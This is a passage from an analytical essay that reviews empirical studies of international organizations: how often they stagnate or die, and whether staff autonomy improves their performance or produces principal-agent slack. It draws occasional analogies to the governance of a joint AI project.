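The UN is unusually large and unusually dependent on one member, so broader data are needed to say how common weakness is. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied how many economic organizations still work toward their goals. The sample covers 70 organizations between 1948 and 2013, all of which have had a headquarters and staff and aim at free trade among their members or something more ambitious. Gray left out the hundreds of trade agreements that exist only as treaties.

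For each year, Gray checked whether the organization was active, using a reference work called the *Yearbook of International Organizations*. The other test was whether the members traded as much with one another as one would expect. Economists usually estimate this with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. Gray subtracted the predicted trade from the actual trade and added up the results for all pairs of members. Each organization then fell into one of these groups for that year:

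- Alive: it held at least one meeting, and its members traded as much as the model predicted or more.
- Zombie: it showed some activity, but its members traded less than predicted.
- Dead: the *Yearbook* did not list it or called it inactive, however much its members traded.

About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. These appear to be shares of yearly observations, so an organization that stagnated for a decade and then recovered counts toward more than one group. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and met in full again only after the Arab Spring. Gray codes it as a zombie from 1994 and as alive in 2013.

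The activity test is lenient, since one meeting a year is enough to pass. The trade test is harder to interpret, because a war or a hostile neighbor can hold trade down however good the secretariat is, and countries in several trade agreements may owe their trade to any of them. Gray recognizes this overlap and uses trade as a minimum standard for the members' progress. Still, the results agree well with other scholars' ratings of the same kind of organization (the reliability score is 0.83, where 1 is perfect consistency).

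A zombie organization can also be useful for something other than its original purpose. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, never freed much trade among its members. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it has since built a peacekeeping system that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. A measure based on trade doesn't capture this security work, although Gray tries to account for such changes of mission in additional tests.

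Gray's more recent policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), replaces the three groups with life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. It compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record. Gray now stresses that stagnation need not be failure, because an organization that keeps meeting preserves its legal authority and experience until governments want to use them again. The brief also separates organizations whose members have lost interest from those whose staff lack the capacity to do the work. More money could help where staff lack capacity, but it would do little for an organization that its members no longer want.

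The 38 percent figure is therefore good evidence that many economic organizations achieve little of what they promised, but not that organizations in other fields do the same. A trade organization succeeds only if governments lower their own barriers, which its staff cannot do for them. A vaccination program or a laboratory produces much of its output itself, so it might fail more or less often, and for different reasons.

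### How organizations end

A larger count covers every field. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. The dead ones had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as dead if its members formally ended it or it showed no activity for ten years. The endings were of several kinds:

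| How the organization ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor took over its work | 61 | League of Nations |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | Warsaw Pact |
| It fell into disuse | 48 | Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged with or joined another organization | 40 | European Space Research Organization |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community |
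| Unknown | 6 | |

(The categories add up to 217, one fewer than the stated total.)

Many of these deaths were not failures from weakness. When the European Space Research Organization merged with a sister body to form the European Space Agency in 1975, its members were strengthening their cooperation. The Coal and Steel Community ended when its fixed-term treaty expired, long after the European Union had outgrown it. The Warsaw Pact ended because it had lost its purpose. Altogether, 101 of the 218 organizations passed work to a successor or merged with another body.

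Disuse, the closest match to weakness, accounts for 48 cases, or about 9 percent of all the organizations in the data. But that figure is too low to stand for weakness in general, because the way an organization ended is not a good guide to how well it worked. The League of Nations counts as a succession, although governments replaced it after it had failed at its main task of preventing war. Some of the 58 dissolved organizations may have been too weak to be worth keeping, while other organizations that are just as weak are still open and count as survivors.

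Wars and political upheavals explain much of the timing. In the 1940s, 29 percent of existing organizations ended, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The type of work matters too. Excluding mergers and successions, and with other characteristics held equal, security organizations ended at about 1.8 times the rate of economic ones, and technical and scientific organizations at less than half the economic rate. A joint AI project would have something in common with both groups, so its designers can't clearly forecast its survival from these averages.

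The First World War shows the same difference on a small scale. Of 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 were gone by 1929, including both security organizations but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The survivors included the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, whose narrow jobs were useful to almost everyone. Guzman's preference for narrow tasks looks reasonable, at least where the problem itself is narrow.

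These figures also cast doubt on the idea that international organizations are nearly impossible to abolish. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that in most of the deaths, the member states explicitly decided to close the organization. This is some evidence against widespread runaway autonomy, but it is not decisive, because an organization that its members wanted to close and couldn't would be among the 343 survivors. Neither Eilstrup-Sangiovanni nor Gray counts runaway organizations, so their data can show that idleness and closure are common but not the ratio of weak organizations to runaway ones.

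### Whether independence keeps an organization alive

If fear of runaway staff makes organizations weak, those with more independent staff should do better. Gray tests something close to this, using a measure of autonomy taken from another scholar's earlier work. It runs from 0 to 5 and describes what an organization's institutions do in practice. An organization scores 1 if its institutions are purely nominal, 2 if its staff collect information and give advice, and 3 if it can amend proposals. The EU, which can veto proposals, scores 4.

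Gray finds that more autonomous organizations were more likely to be alive and less likely to be dead or zombies. The evidence is stronger for death than for zombie status. In the main estimates, the link between low autonomy and zombie status is significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard under which chance alone would produce an apparent link up to one time in ten. The link is not significant even at that level when Gray compares zombies with all other organizations and includes both main explanations at once.

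The other explanation is that some organizations cannot attract good staff. Gray had no direct measure of staff quality and instead used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in the city where the secretariat sits. Organizations in cities with high hardship pay were more often zombies. The Caribbean Community, for example, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honor the country's prime minister. Guyana was fairly prosperous by regional standards then but later became much poorer and more violent. A consultants' report in 2012 found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. Young professionals stayed long enough to improve their résumés and then left. No member had intended this weakness, and neither a restrictive charter nor unpaid dues explain it.

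Success could be the cause of autonomy rather than its result. Governments may let officials work independently because the organization is already doing well, or because the members agree so closely that they see little risk. Gray controls for how similarly the members vote at the UN, which partly addresses this problem. Gray also measures autonomy in practice, because founders who expected failure might have written little autonomy into the charter. But autonomy in practice is just as open to the problem, since members are more likely to respect the staff's independence in an organization they value. Most of Gray's examples also score 3 or less for autonomy, so while the study suggests that a staff with some freedom does better than one with almost none, it provides little evidence about what happens when officials have a great deal.

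A few organizations in the past have had a great deal of autonomy. The European Commission for the Control of the Danube, which governments set up in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, had its own ships, police and courts. It collected dues from passing vessels, borrowed on private markets, and issued binding regulations without asking member states to approve each one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks it plausible that this authority and practical expertise helped it survive the First World War, when most other European organizations ended. But governments still had power over it. Under the postwar settlement it lost Russia, Germany, Austria and Turkey as members, and it ended in 1939 as Russian power grew in the region.

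## The case that interference by powerful states is the main problem

International organizations often lack money or authority because one or more governments decided they should. Lall, a political economist at Oxford, bases a theory of failure on such decisions. Lall accepts that staff have their own aims but thinks these mostly fit the organization's mandate, and that governments are more likely to stray from it. If so, organizations whose staff can resist governments should perform best. Lall tested this on 54 institutions and found that performance rises with autonomy in practice but hardly at all with formal autonomy. The relation is probably real for aid agencies and development banks, though some of it may reflect donors' preferences and which kinds of work are easy to rate.

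### Why governments turn on what they founded

Before an organization exists, governments can gain from it only by agreeing on a shared purpose. No government would knowingly join a body whose charter promised to serve one other member, and a powerful country that forced others to join would gain little compared with acting alone. Once the organization is running, it has things worth taking: other countries' money, information about them, and an approval that makes one country's policy look like the wish of the whole world. Its work also creates winners and losers whom nobody could identify at the founding.

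Suppose ten countries set up a common food reserve, and one of them later presses the staff to buy from its own farmers at a high price. Its farmers gain 20 and the reserve loses 40. All ten members share the loss equally, so the country bears 4 and ends up 16 ahead. But if all ten do the same, each gains 20 and loses 40. Every member would therefore have promised at the founding not to do this, but later has a reason to break the promise. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. Lall calls it the Jekyll and Hyde problem, after Robert Louis Stevenson's story of a respectable doctor who turns into a violent criminal.

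One of Lall's examples is the WHO. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Donald Trump stopped American payments to the organization, accusing it of mismanaging the outbreak and covering it up, and in July he gave notice that the United States would leave. Many observers thought Trump wanted to deflect criticism of the American response. Joe Biden reversed the decision in January 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal four years later. Interference of this kind weakens organizations, as the WHO lost money and credibility when it most needed them. Such interference is also hard to identify, because a government may stop paying when it honestly thinks an organization has failed. Lall's rule of thumb is that members rarely change a policy for a common purpose, and when they do, many of them act together.

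Lall gives three reasons for trusting staff more than governments. Officials who want a larger budget are more likely to get it if donors think the organization works well. International organizations can rarely force anyone to do anything, so officials who want influence need a reputation for competence. People who care about hunger or disease are also more likely to apply to an agency that deals with them. The theory holds as long as officials support the mandate more, on average, than governments do, even if they aren't selfless.

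### How staff become independent in practice

Governments have solved a similar problem at home. A finance minister who promises low inflation may be tempted to print money before an election, so many countries leave monetary policy to an independent central bank protected by domestic law. International organizations have no comparable protection. A member that punishes another for breaking the rules bears the burden alone, while all the members benefit, and the countries strong enough to do it are often the ones that want to break the rules. Randall Stone, who also studies informal influence, thinks powerful states follow the rules in ordinary times and weaker states accept exceptions when the stakes are high. Lall thinks powerful states break the rules more often than Stone suggests and that weaker states resent it more.

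Outside partners can help staff protect themselves from government interference. A charity that delivers an agency's food has its own reputation at stake, so it has reason to lobby its government when that government interferes. Partners can also supply money that governments don't control and expertise for the staff's proposals. Lall expects partnerships to protect staff best when they are numerous, involve real work and include several kinds of partner, such as charities, companies and research institutes.

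Staff also gain freedom when governments cannot easily monitor their work. Delegates can attend negotiations that a secretariat hosts. They can follow compliance reports, which their own governments usually write, and technical assistance projects, which the receiving governments help run. Checking how staff design a loan program, choose projects to finance or run a relief operation in a war zone is much harder. A delegate who knows less than the staff will struggle to object or propose alternatives.

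Vaubel would expect staff to use this freedom for their own benefit. Lall's answer is partly that officials need a good reputation. But that need restrains them only if outsiders can tell good work from bad, which is hardest in the work that gives staff the most freedom. Food aid is a favorable case for Lall because hungry people and the charities feeding them notice when food doesn't arrive.

### The test on 54 institutions

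Lall points out that earlier writers who blamed runaway staff had studied organizations one at a time. Donor governments have since made it possible to compare many. Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and MOPAN, a network of 18 donors, have published systematic ratings of organizations they fund. Lall collected 421 sets of these ratings for 2008 to 2018, covering results, financial management, strategy and the use of information about performance. He condensed each donor's ratings into a single score.

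To measure actual autonomy, Lall surveyed senior officials at all 54 institutions and combined their answers with financial accounts. The resulting index runs from 0 to 6:

- Staff control of the agenda: one point each if staff propose new policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda.
- Decisions: one point if the governing body decides by simple majority, half a point if it needs a larger majority, and nothing if it needs unanimity or if members have unequal votes.
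- Outside contributions: up to one point, for the share of contributions that comes from sources other than states.
- Earned income: up to one point, for the share of income that the organization earns itself, for example from investments or fees.

An index of formal autonomy applies the same questions to the founding rules. The two indices are almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Almost half of the institutions have at least one governing body that may decide by majority but in practice waits for consensus. However, staff usually have more say over the agenda than the rules give them.

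Lall then compared autonomy with performance, controlling for the number of members, how much their foreign policies differ and how many subjects the organization covers. A one-standard-deviation increase in actual autonomy, about one point on the index, is associated with a rise from the middle of the performance distribution to the 74th percentile. A one-standard-deviation increase in formal autonomy is associated with a rise only to the 52nd. The relationship with actual autonomy appears in all six donors' ratings, although the Danish estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The relationship is positive for 48 of the 51 separate indicators and statistically significant for 26.

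As in Gray's study, good performance could also cause autonomy. To separate the two directions, Lall used two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts each organization's autonomy from characteristics that its performance is unlikely to affect, such as its tasks, partnerships and age. The second tests whether this predicted autonomy goes with better ratings. It does, and the estimate is larger than before. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy takes an organization from the middle to the 86th percentile. The estimates are statistically significant for every set of ratings except MOPAN's.

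Performance also seems to affect autonomy. The estimated effect is positive in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis, but significant in only eight. Lall concludes that autonomy affects performance more strongly than performance affects autonomy. The effect of autonomy is more consistent, but it may not be larger. On average, better performance raises autonomy by about 1.1 standard deviations, while greater autonomy raises performance by about 0.8.

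The method also depends on the doubtful assumption that partnerships and tasks affect performance only through autonomy. A charity with trucks and local staff helps an agency deliver food whether or not it also keeps governments from interfering, and Lall acknowledges that agencies take on partners partly to fill such gaps. Donors may also give high marks more readily for vaccinating children than for hosting conferences. Lall reports that the results still support the theory when partnerships are dropped as a predictor, and when the only predictors are features that come directly from an organization's design, but an organization's tasks may still affect its ratings directly.

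### Whether donors can judge

All the ratings come from donor governments, most of them rich. Lall replies that aid agencies produced the ratings without involvement from the parts of government that handle diplomacy. The British and Australian evaluators also consulted small charities in poor countries. The donors tend to agree, with an average correlation of 0.49 between their scores. A biased donor would presumably favor organizations it controls, which would make autonomous ones look worse and hide the relation Lall found.

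These replies help but don't settle the matter. The Danish and Dutch evaluators drew on MOPAN's surveys and on the British evaluation, so some of the agreement is not independent. The bias could also favor Lall's theory. In most UN agencies each country has one vote and poorer countries are the majority, so a rich donor might well give high marks to staff who can resist that majority.

The World Bank raises a related problem. It has the highest average rating of any organization, although the United States has enough votes there to block major decisions and, as the research on its lending suggests, some influence over who gets money. The donors may not mark an organization down for interference that suits them. It is therefore hard to accept the strongest version of the theory, Lall's claim in a University of Oxford announcement of the book that institutions can be effective only if powerful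 members don't "capture" them.

### Three food agencies in Rome

Lall's comparison of three UN agencies relies less on donors' opinions. The FAO, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) all work on food security and have their headquarters in Rome. Their membership and governing structures are also much alike, but their ratings are far apart, as Lall's data show:

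| | FAO | IFAD | World Food Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance rank (of 54) | 44 | 9 | 11 |
| Actual autonomy (0 to 6) | 1.22 | 3.82 | 3.53 |
| Formal autonomy (0 to 6) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.67 |
| Strength of partnerships (0 to about 5) | 1.05 | 2.75 | 4.65 |

The FAO's 1945 constitution gave it a great deal of formal independence. The director-general could propose policies and draft the budget, and a committee of independent experts, with no government delegates, supervised the work. In 1946 the first director-general, John Boyd Orr, proposed a World Food Board to steady prices, hold an emergency reserve and send surplus food to hungry countries. The United States feared that the board would lower the price of American exports and end the use of food aid for political purposes, while Britain feared that it would make imports more expensive. The two governments had the plan sent to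 a commission of member states, which rejected it and recommended replacing the expert committee with a council of 18 governments. The members made that change in 1947. A more modest plan for moving surpluses also failed in 1949, after five large food producers led the resistance to it.

This is Lall's clearest example of governments taking back independence they had granted, but one can also read it as Guzman might. Orr wanted to keep governments off the World Food Board altogether while asking them for the money and food to run it. Their refusal left the FAO weak, but it was not obviously an abuse.

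The idea of interference by a few powerful members fits the FAO's next decades even less well. By the 1970s, developing countries had a large majority, and in 1976 they elected Edouard Saouma as director-general over the candidate the United States preferred. Policy proposals often came from the secretariat of the developing countries' alliance, the Group of 77, which had its own office at the FAO. In the 1980s the rich countries insisted on a budget that did not grow in real terms, and repeatedly delayed or withheld their contributions. Lall counts both sides' behavior as capture, but a bloc with most of the votes is not a small group of powerful members, and much of the paralysis came from a divided membership.

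In 2007 an independent evaluation found the FAO in "a serious state of crisis". The evaluation's staff survey supports Lall's view of officials' motives, since 93 percent of respondents strongly supported the organization's goals. Only 17 percent thought people at the right level were making the decisions. Other evidence from the FAO fits Vaubel's view better. Lall reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the organization repeatedly turned down chances to work with other bodies because it feared competition and a loss of authority. In the years when donors rated the FAO, it listed an average of 36 partners, compared with 66 for the whole sample, and more than 60 percent of its partnerships were purely symbolic.

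The World Food Programme began in 1961 as a three-year experiment under the FAO and the UN, with few powers of its own. At the end of the 1960s it handled only 5 percent of the world's food aid. It gained a larger role during the food crisis of the early 1970s, when it used cargo planes, trucks and camel trains to get food to 25 million people in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Governments then gave it an emergency grain reserve and a wider mandate. Its staff began writing the project proposals that receiving governments were supposed to submit, and the governing committee almost never rejected one.

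The staff used this freedom during the Cold War to win approval for projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam over American opposition. A study that Lall cites compared food aid to 114 countries between 1975 and 1998. It found that the Programme sent more where local food was scarce, while direct American aid hardly responded to scarcity. The study is some of the best evidence for the theory because it measures where the food went and doesn't depend on anyone's rating.

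The Programme also kept its administrative costs to about 6 percent of spending between 2000 and 2018, while the FAO's averaged 14 percent from 2007 to 2018. (That comparison is less telling, since an agency that ships millions of tons of food will have a low administrative share almost automatically.)

Formal rules mattered more in this history than Lall's statistics suggest. The rules allowed majority votes, and the United States usually chose not to block consensus on the Cold War projects because it expected to lose such a vote. In the 1980s the Programme's director, James Ingram, fought the FAO's control over the Programme's staff and money, helped by a UN legal opinion that the FAO had exceeded its formal authority. Reforms in 1991 then made the Programme independent of the FAO. Formal powers probably do little by themselves, but they can help officials who already have allies and a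 good record.

Governments created IFAD after the 1974 World Food Conference to finance farming projects in poor countries, and it also began with tight formal limits. Lall attributes its freedom to partnerships, especially with civil society groups, and to the specialized work of designing and financing projects, which delegates find hard to supervise.

### Four health organizations

Lall finds a similar split in global health. The autonomy and performance of the WHO and UNAIDS declined over the years, while those of Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund improved. In the overall ranking, Gavi comes 3rd, the Global Fund 10th, UNAIDS 25th and the WHO 43rd. The UNAIDS case suggests a limit to Johnson's argument about insulation, because according to Lall its unusual board did not preserve its independence.

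Gavi and the Global Fund are partnerships in which charities and companies sit on the board alongside governments. They are also much younger than the WHO and have narrower mandates, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference. The Global Fund's board could still correct the organization, as it did after the critical audits.

### Whether autonomous organizations answer to anyone

Lall argues that organizations that governments cannot easily control can still be accountable through newer mechanisms, which mainly serve people outside government. These include public access to documents, independent evaluation offices and procedures for hearing complaints from people whom a project has harmed. Lall tracked such mechanisms back to 1960 and reports that strong partnerships and work that is hard to monitor, the same features that make staff independent, also make organizations more likely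 to adopt them. The mechanisms can also improve performance by exposing problems that staff would otherwise miss or hide.

Outside scrutiny is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but not a full answer to the fear of runaway staff. An evaluation office can publish a scathing report, and villagers can complain about a dam, but neither can dismiss the executive head or end a program. Members who want to correct an organization still need votes, appointments or money. Scrutiny makes those powers more useful because it helps members see when to use them.

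### Political control in unpredictable places

For *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig compiled ratings of more than 14,000 aid projects from nine agencies, including the World Bank and several national aid agencies, and found a similar pattern. In stable countries, how tightly political overseers controlled an agency made little difference to its results. In less predictable countries, the results of tightly controlled agencies fell further than those of agencies whose staff had more freedom.

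Honig argues that officials who constantly have to justify themselves to politicians choose targets they can count, then keep working toward them after local conditions have changed. Case studies of American and British aid in Liberia and South Africa suggest that tight control does less harm when results are easy to measure and more when staff need to use their judgment, as they do when helping to reform a ministry.

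Lall cites Honig's work among the studies that link autonomy to better performance. Honig's work is good evidence against micromanagement, and a joint AI project would probably face many unpredictable decisions. But Honig mostly studied the freedom to adapt projects to local conditions. The governments behind these agencies could still replace their leaders or cut off their funding, so the results are weak evidence about staff whom nobody can overrule.

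### A sample without dangerous technology

The institutions in Lall's data mostly lend money, deliver aid, give advice or host negotiations. The sample covers a fairly similar mix of subjects to the wider population of international organizations, but donors chose which bodies to rate, mainly by how much money they had given each one. It therefore probably excludes any organization that had alienated its donors so badly that they had all stopped paying. It also has no nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorate. The closest to a joint research project is CGIAR, a group of agricultural research institutes, which ranks 29th.

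None of these bodies held technology its staff could have used to seriously harm members. When a relief agency misuses its freedom, it wastes food and money, and governments can stop contributing. In 2018, nearly four-fifths of the World Food Programme's contributions still came from states. Lall estimates how average performance changes with autonomy among organizations of this kind. The same average could hold even if a few organizations with much more dangerous resources failed disastrously.

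A secret AI laboratory might also have only one of Lall's two sources of autonomy. Its work would be hard to monitor, but secrecy would keep out most of the charities, companies and research institutes that work with an aid agency. Those partners help staff resist governments, and are also the most likely to notice when staff go wrong.

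## How much slack the principal-agent studies find

Lall's index measures how much freedom officials have, but officials with a lot of freedom may still do what the members want. To find out whether they do, researchers have to establish what the members wanted, what the staff did, and whether the members then corrected it. All three are hard to observe because members disagree with one another, staff do much of their work out of sight, and a correction can look like an ordinary budget cut. The studies that have tried find signs of slack in a majority of the UN institutions they compare, and that members can often respond to it. They reveal much less about slack that members have not noticed or have decided to tolerate.

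Heldt and three co-authors describe two ways to detect slack, both from research on American politics. The direct way is to compare the principal's stated wishes with what the agent does. It works best where the agent leaves a detailed record, as a bank does with its loans. The indirect way is to look for the principal's reaction, assuming that members who add inspectors or cut a budget are probably responding to slack. This makes it easier to compare many organizations, but it can't detect slack that nobody reacted to.

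### The World Bank's environmental lending

In the 1980s the World Bank financed a highway through the rain forest in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. Settlers followed the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases that were deadly to the indigenous people. Projects like this one led to the protest groups that still turn up at the Bank's meetings. Congressional leaders in the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, threatened to withdraw funding.

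Nielson and Tierney examined every loan the World Bank made between 1980 and 2000 and sorted them into traditional projects (such as dams, roads and sewers), agriculture, finance, social projects and environmental projects. BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims* reports that traditional loans made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980, but social and environmental projects had become the most common types by 1998. Lending improved significantly after 1985 and after 1992, the years when Congress increased its pressure. Nielson compared the process to turning an ocean liner.

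In their account, members can bring an organization back into line by choosing its staff, monitoring it, adding procedural checks or changing its contract. They cite the World Bank as evidence that this works. The timing supports them, but they have only two dates, and concern about the environment was growing in many countries in those years, not only in the US Congress.

Nielson points out that the Bank had long been building what its member governments asked for, and that the environment was not a high priority until the 1970s. The members' wishes then changed, and the Bank was slow to follow. This is still slack, but it comes more from habit than from ambition, and there is probably a lot of it wherever members change their minds quickly.

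It is also unclear which members had changed their minds, since Brazil presumably wanted its highway. What looks like the members regaining control may partly be the largest member getting its way, even if many people would approve of the result.

Tamar Gutner, a political scientist who also favors principal-agent theory, questioned how new Nielson and Tierney's model was and criticized their methods and data. Nielson and Tierney replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005). The larger disagreement is about what loan categories can show. In *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance* (2005), Gutner starts from the Bank's uneven environmental performance, which persisted despite numerous reforms. A loan's category shows what the money was for, but not whether the project protected a forest or whether anyone enforced the environmental rules on a nearby road project.

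Gutner has two explanations for this gap, and neither requires staff with aims of their own. First, states sometimes give an organization complex tasks that conflict, which Gutner calls *antinomic delegation*. A bank that has to lend quickly and also study every project's environmental effects will fall short on one of the two. Second, the Bank is a principal as well as an agent, since it relies on borrowing governments to carry out the projects. If a ministry ignores the conditions of its loan, the result can look like slack by the Bank's staff when most of it is slack by the ministry.

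The World Bank's own 2002 evaluation, *Promoting Environmental Sustainability in Development*, supports both sides. It reports a steady increase in environmental activities, as Nielson and Tierney's data would suggest, but it also found that weak accountability and inadequate controls hampered the environmental safeguards. The Bank's environmental guidelines did not cover the structural and programmatic loans that made up almost half of its lending, and staff did not regularly raise the environment in economic discussions with governments.

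So the members changed what the Bank lent money for, but had much less success changing how its staff handled environmental risks. Nielson could answer that the more important change was the decline in loans for damaging projects, which does show up in the loan categories. Still, a member that judged the Bank by its portfolio would have thought the problem was closer to being solved than it was.

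### The European Commission and Court

Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, asks how far the European Commission and the European Court of Justice can push integration beyond what governments want. Governments can monitor the Commission through standing committees that look for trouble ("police patrols") or through complaints and lawsuits from the people affected ("fire alarms"). They can then punish it with tools such as budgets and appointments.

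Each of these sanctions requires enough governments to vote for it. Pollack's central point is that an agent can exploit disagreement among its principals, departing from what most of them want as long as too few will vote to punish it. The number of votes needed varies widely. The Council, where the governments vote, can overturn some Commission decisions by a qualified majority, and Pollack notes that it has done so. But changing the Commission's powers in the treaties requires every government to agree and every country to ratify the change. Pollack calls this the "nuclear option", very effective but very hard to use.

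Voting rules also affect how much the Commission can shape new laws. Under one procedure, the Council needed unanimity both to adopt a Commission proposal and to amend it. Any government could block the proposal, so the Commission had little influence. Under another procedure, a qualified majority could adopt the proposal, but only a unanimous Council could amend it. The Commission then only had to propose a text that a qualified majority preferred to having no law.

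Pollack tested principal-agent theory on the negotiations that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam. Governments gave new powers to the Commission, the Court and especially the European Parliament, but attached elaborate safeguards to them, as the theory predicts. The three bodies also tried to influence the treaty, but had little success because the governments were already well informed about the issues.

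Principal-agent theory explains delegation by the tasks that governments want done, such as monitoring one another or filling gaps in a treaty. Pollack found that this explanation fits the Commission and the Court but not the European Parliament's legislative and budgetary powers, which governments granted largely out of concern for democratic legitimacy.

Governments are likely to be strongest in treaty negotiations, where they are all at the table, know the subject and each have a veto. Pollack warns against generalizing from such negotiations to the EU's daily business, where its supranational bodies are far more powerful. The Amsterdam negotiation is therefore good evidence that the member governments still controlled the rules, but weak evidence about how much slack there was between treaties.

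### Sixteen UN institutions

The broadest of these studies, by Heldt and colleagues, compares 16 UN institutions. It draws on 23 management reports by the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates 28 parts of the UN system. It includes every institution on which the unit had published a report in its standard format, the earliest from 1999. The World Tourism Organization counts as two cases, before and after a reorganization, which brings the total to 17.

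The slack score is based on four possible reactions by members: hiring someone to evaluate the organization, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget, and reducing its staff. An organization scores 0 for none of these, 0.3 for one, 0.7 for two and 1 for three or more. A reaction counts double if the inspectors discussed it at length. Scores above 0.5 count as slack.

By this measure, 11 of the 16 institutions showed slack at some point. Six of them got the full score, including the Universal Postal Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The World Food Programme and the International Civil Aviation Organization showed none.

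The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that reliably went with slack, a method called qualitative comparative analysis. They considered whether the staffing rules favored the secretariat or the member states, how widely the head of the organization delegated decisions to departments, how much access outside groups had, and how vague the mandate was. Two combinations emerged:

- Staffing rules that favored the secretariat, together with wide access for outside groups. This describes seven of the cases with slack, among them the WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO).
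- Staffing rules that favored the secretariat, together with extensive internal delegation and a vague mandate. This describes three cases, one of which, UNESCO, also fits the other combination.

Together they account for nine of the eleven cases. Control over staffing matters most, as a simple count from the study's data shows:

| Whom the staffing rules favored | Slack | Little or no slack |
|---|---|---|
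| The secretariat | 10 | 1 |
| The member states | 1 | 5 |

The exceptions are informative. At the FAO, managers controlled hiring but there was little slack. Its mandate was precise and outsiders had little access. It also relied heavily on temporary workers, issuing 6,477 short-term contracts in a single year, almost twice the number of its regular staff. People who leave after a few months have little time to develop a common outlook or pursue it. (This is the same FAO that evaluators found in crisis a few years later, so low slack is no guarantee of good work.)

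The UN Office on Drugs and Crime was the opposite case. Donors controlled many of its posts through earmarked money, but it still got the full score for slack. The UN created it in 1997 by merging a drug program with a crime center, and the merger was never completed. Two commissions governed it, each with its own budget, and the UN Development Programme hired most of its field workers. Only some members controlled staff, and officials could easily shift blame from one part of the organization to another.

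The World Tourism Organization provides a before-and-after test. Its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3 after the reorganization, as the staffing rules shifted in the member states' favor. Its departments gained more freedom over the same period, which should have increased slack according to the theory. The test covers only one organization, but comparing it before and after the reorganization removes many of the differences that complicate the other comparisons.

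These results bear on Lall's claim that outside partners help staff do their job. Wide access for outsiders is part of one combination that leads to slack, and Heldt and colleagues suggest that staff can use what outsiders tell them against the members, though they accept that outsiders might also expose misconduct. The World Food Programme showed no slack despite being very open to outsiders and very decentralized. The IAEA, the closest of the sixteen to an organization dealing with dangerous technology, scored 0.3. Its staffing rules favored the members, and its director-general kept tight control through weekly meetings with senior staff.

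### What a reaction proves

The figure of 11 out of 16 depends on treating members' reactions as signs of slack. Heldt and colleagues warn that members may cut a budget for unrelated reasons. This may matter more than their use of four signs suggests, because nine of the eleven institutions had a budget cut. Only seven would still count as having slack if budget cuts were excluded. Two of those, the ILO and the trade and development body UNCTAD, each qualify on a single sign that the researchers counted twice.

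Some of the cuts look doubtful as evidence. UNCTAD's voluntary contributions fell from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010, but those years include the global financial crisis. The UN drugs office gets a point for budget cuts although its total budget had increased substantially. Only the money that donors did not earmark had declined.

The same index would class the UN secretariat as having slack today. Its recent budget and staff cuts count as two signs of slack and give it a score of 0.7, although its trouble comes mainly from unpaid dues. A measure that relies on cuts can therefore count weakness as slack, which seriously limits its use for judging which of the two is more common.

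The members' reaction may also come from only one government. Heldt and colleagues cite UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011, which the United States saw as the secretariat pursuing its own preferences. Russia and many African and Arab states supported the admission. The United States, the largest contributor, was angry enough to stop paying, but its reaction does not show that the staff had defied the members as a group.

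The index can also miss slack, because slack that nobody has punished yet scores zero. Nor does it measure how much harm the slack did or whether members could have stopped it. The result therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of international organizations have escaped their members' control. If anything, the members' reactions suggest that they still had some means of control. Heldt and colleagues add that slack can be useful, citing the European Central Bank's use of a flexible mandate during the euro crisis.

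### When members regain control

Members that try to regain control of an organization don't always succeed. Heldt (2017), in *Regaining control of errant agents*, compares the European Commission in 2015, during the eurozone crisis, with the WHO in the 1990s. Members regain control more easily when they have a centralized monitoring system, when the organization is not too fragmented, and when they can credibly threaten it, for example with a budget cut.

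Fragmentation matters because a penalty may hit the wrong people. If a regional office has ignored the members, cutting the headquarters budget punishes officials who may have had no power over that office. Centralized monitoring helps because members who each have different, partial information will find it harder to agree on what went wrong and who is responsible.

In 1993, inspectors criticized the WHO's work on local health systems. Member states froze its regular budget and major donors cut their funding. A budget freeze may make officials more obedient, but it also leaves them with less money for the work that members were complaining about. If members have no milder penalty, they may have to choose between tolerating slack and weakening the organization.

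The World Bank fits the pattern, though two cases can't establish a general rule. Congress controlled money the Bank needed, and its threat to withhold that money was credible. Hawkins and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that controlling an international organization is not inherently harder than controlling a domestic bureaucracy. They also count the money and effort members spend on monitoring as part of the burden of delegation, so an organization with almost no slack may still take a lot of both to control.

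### Drift with one member and with several

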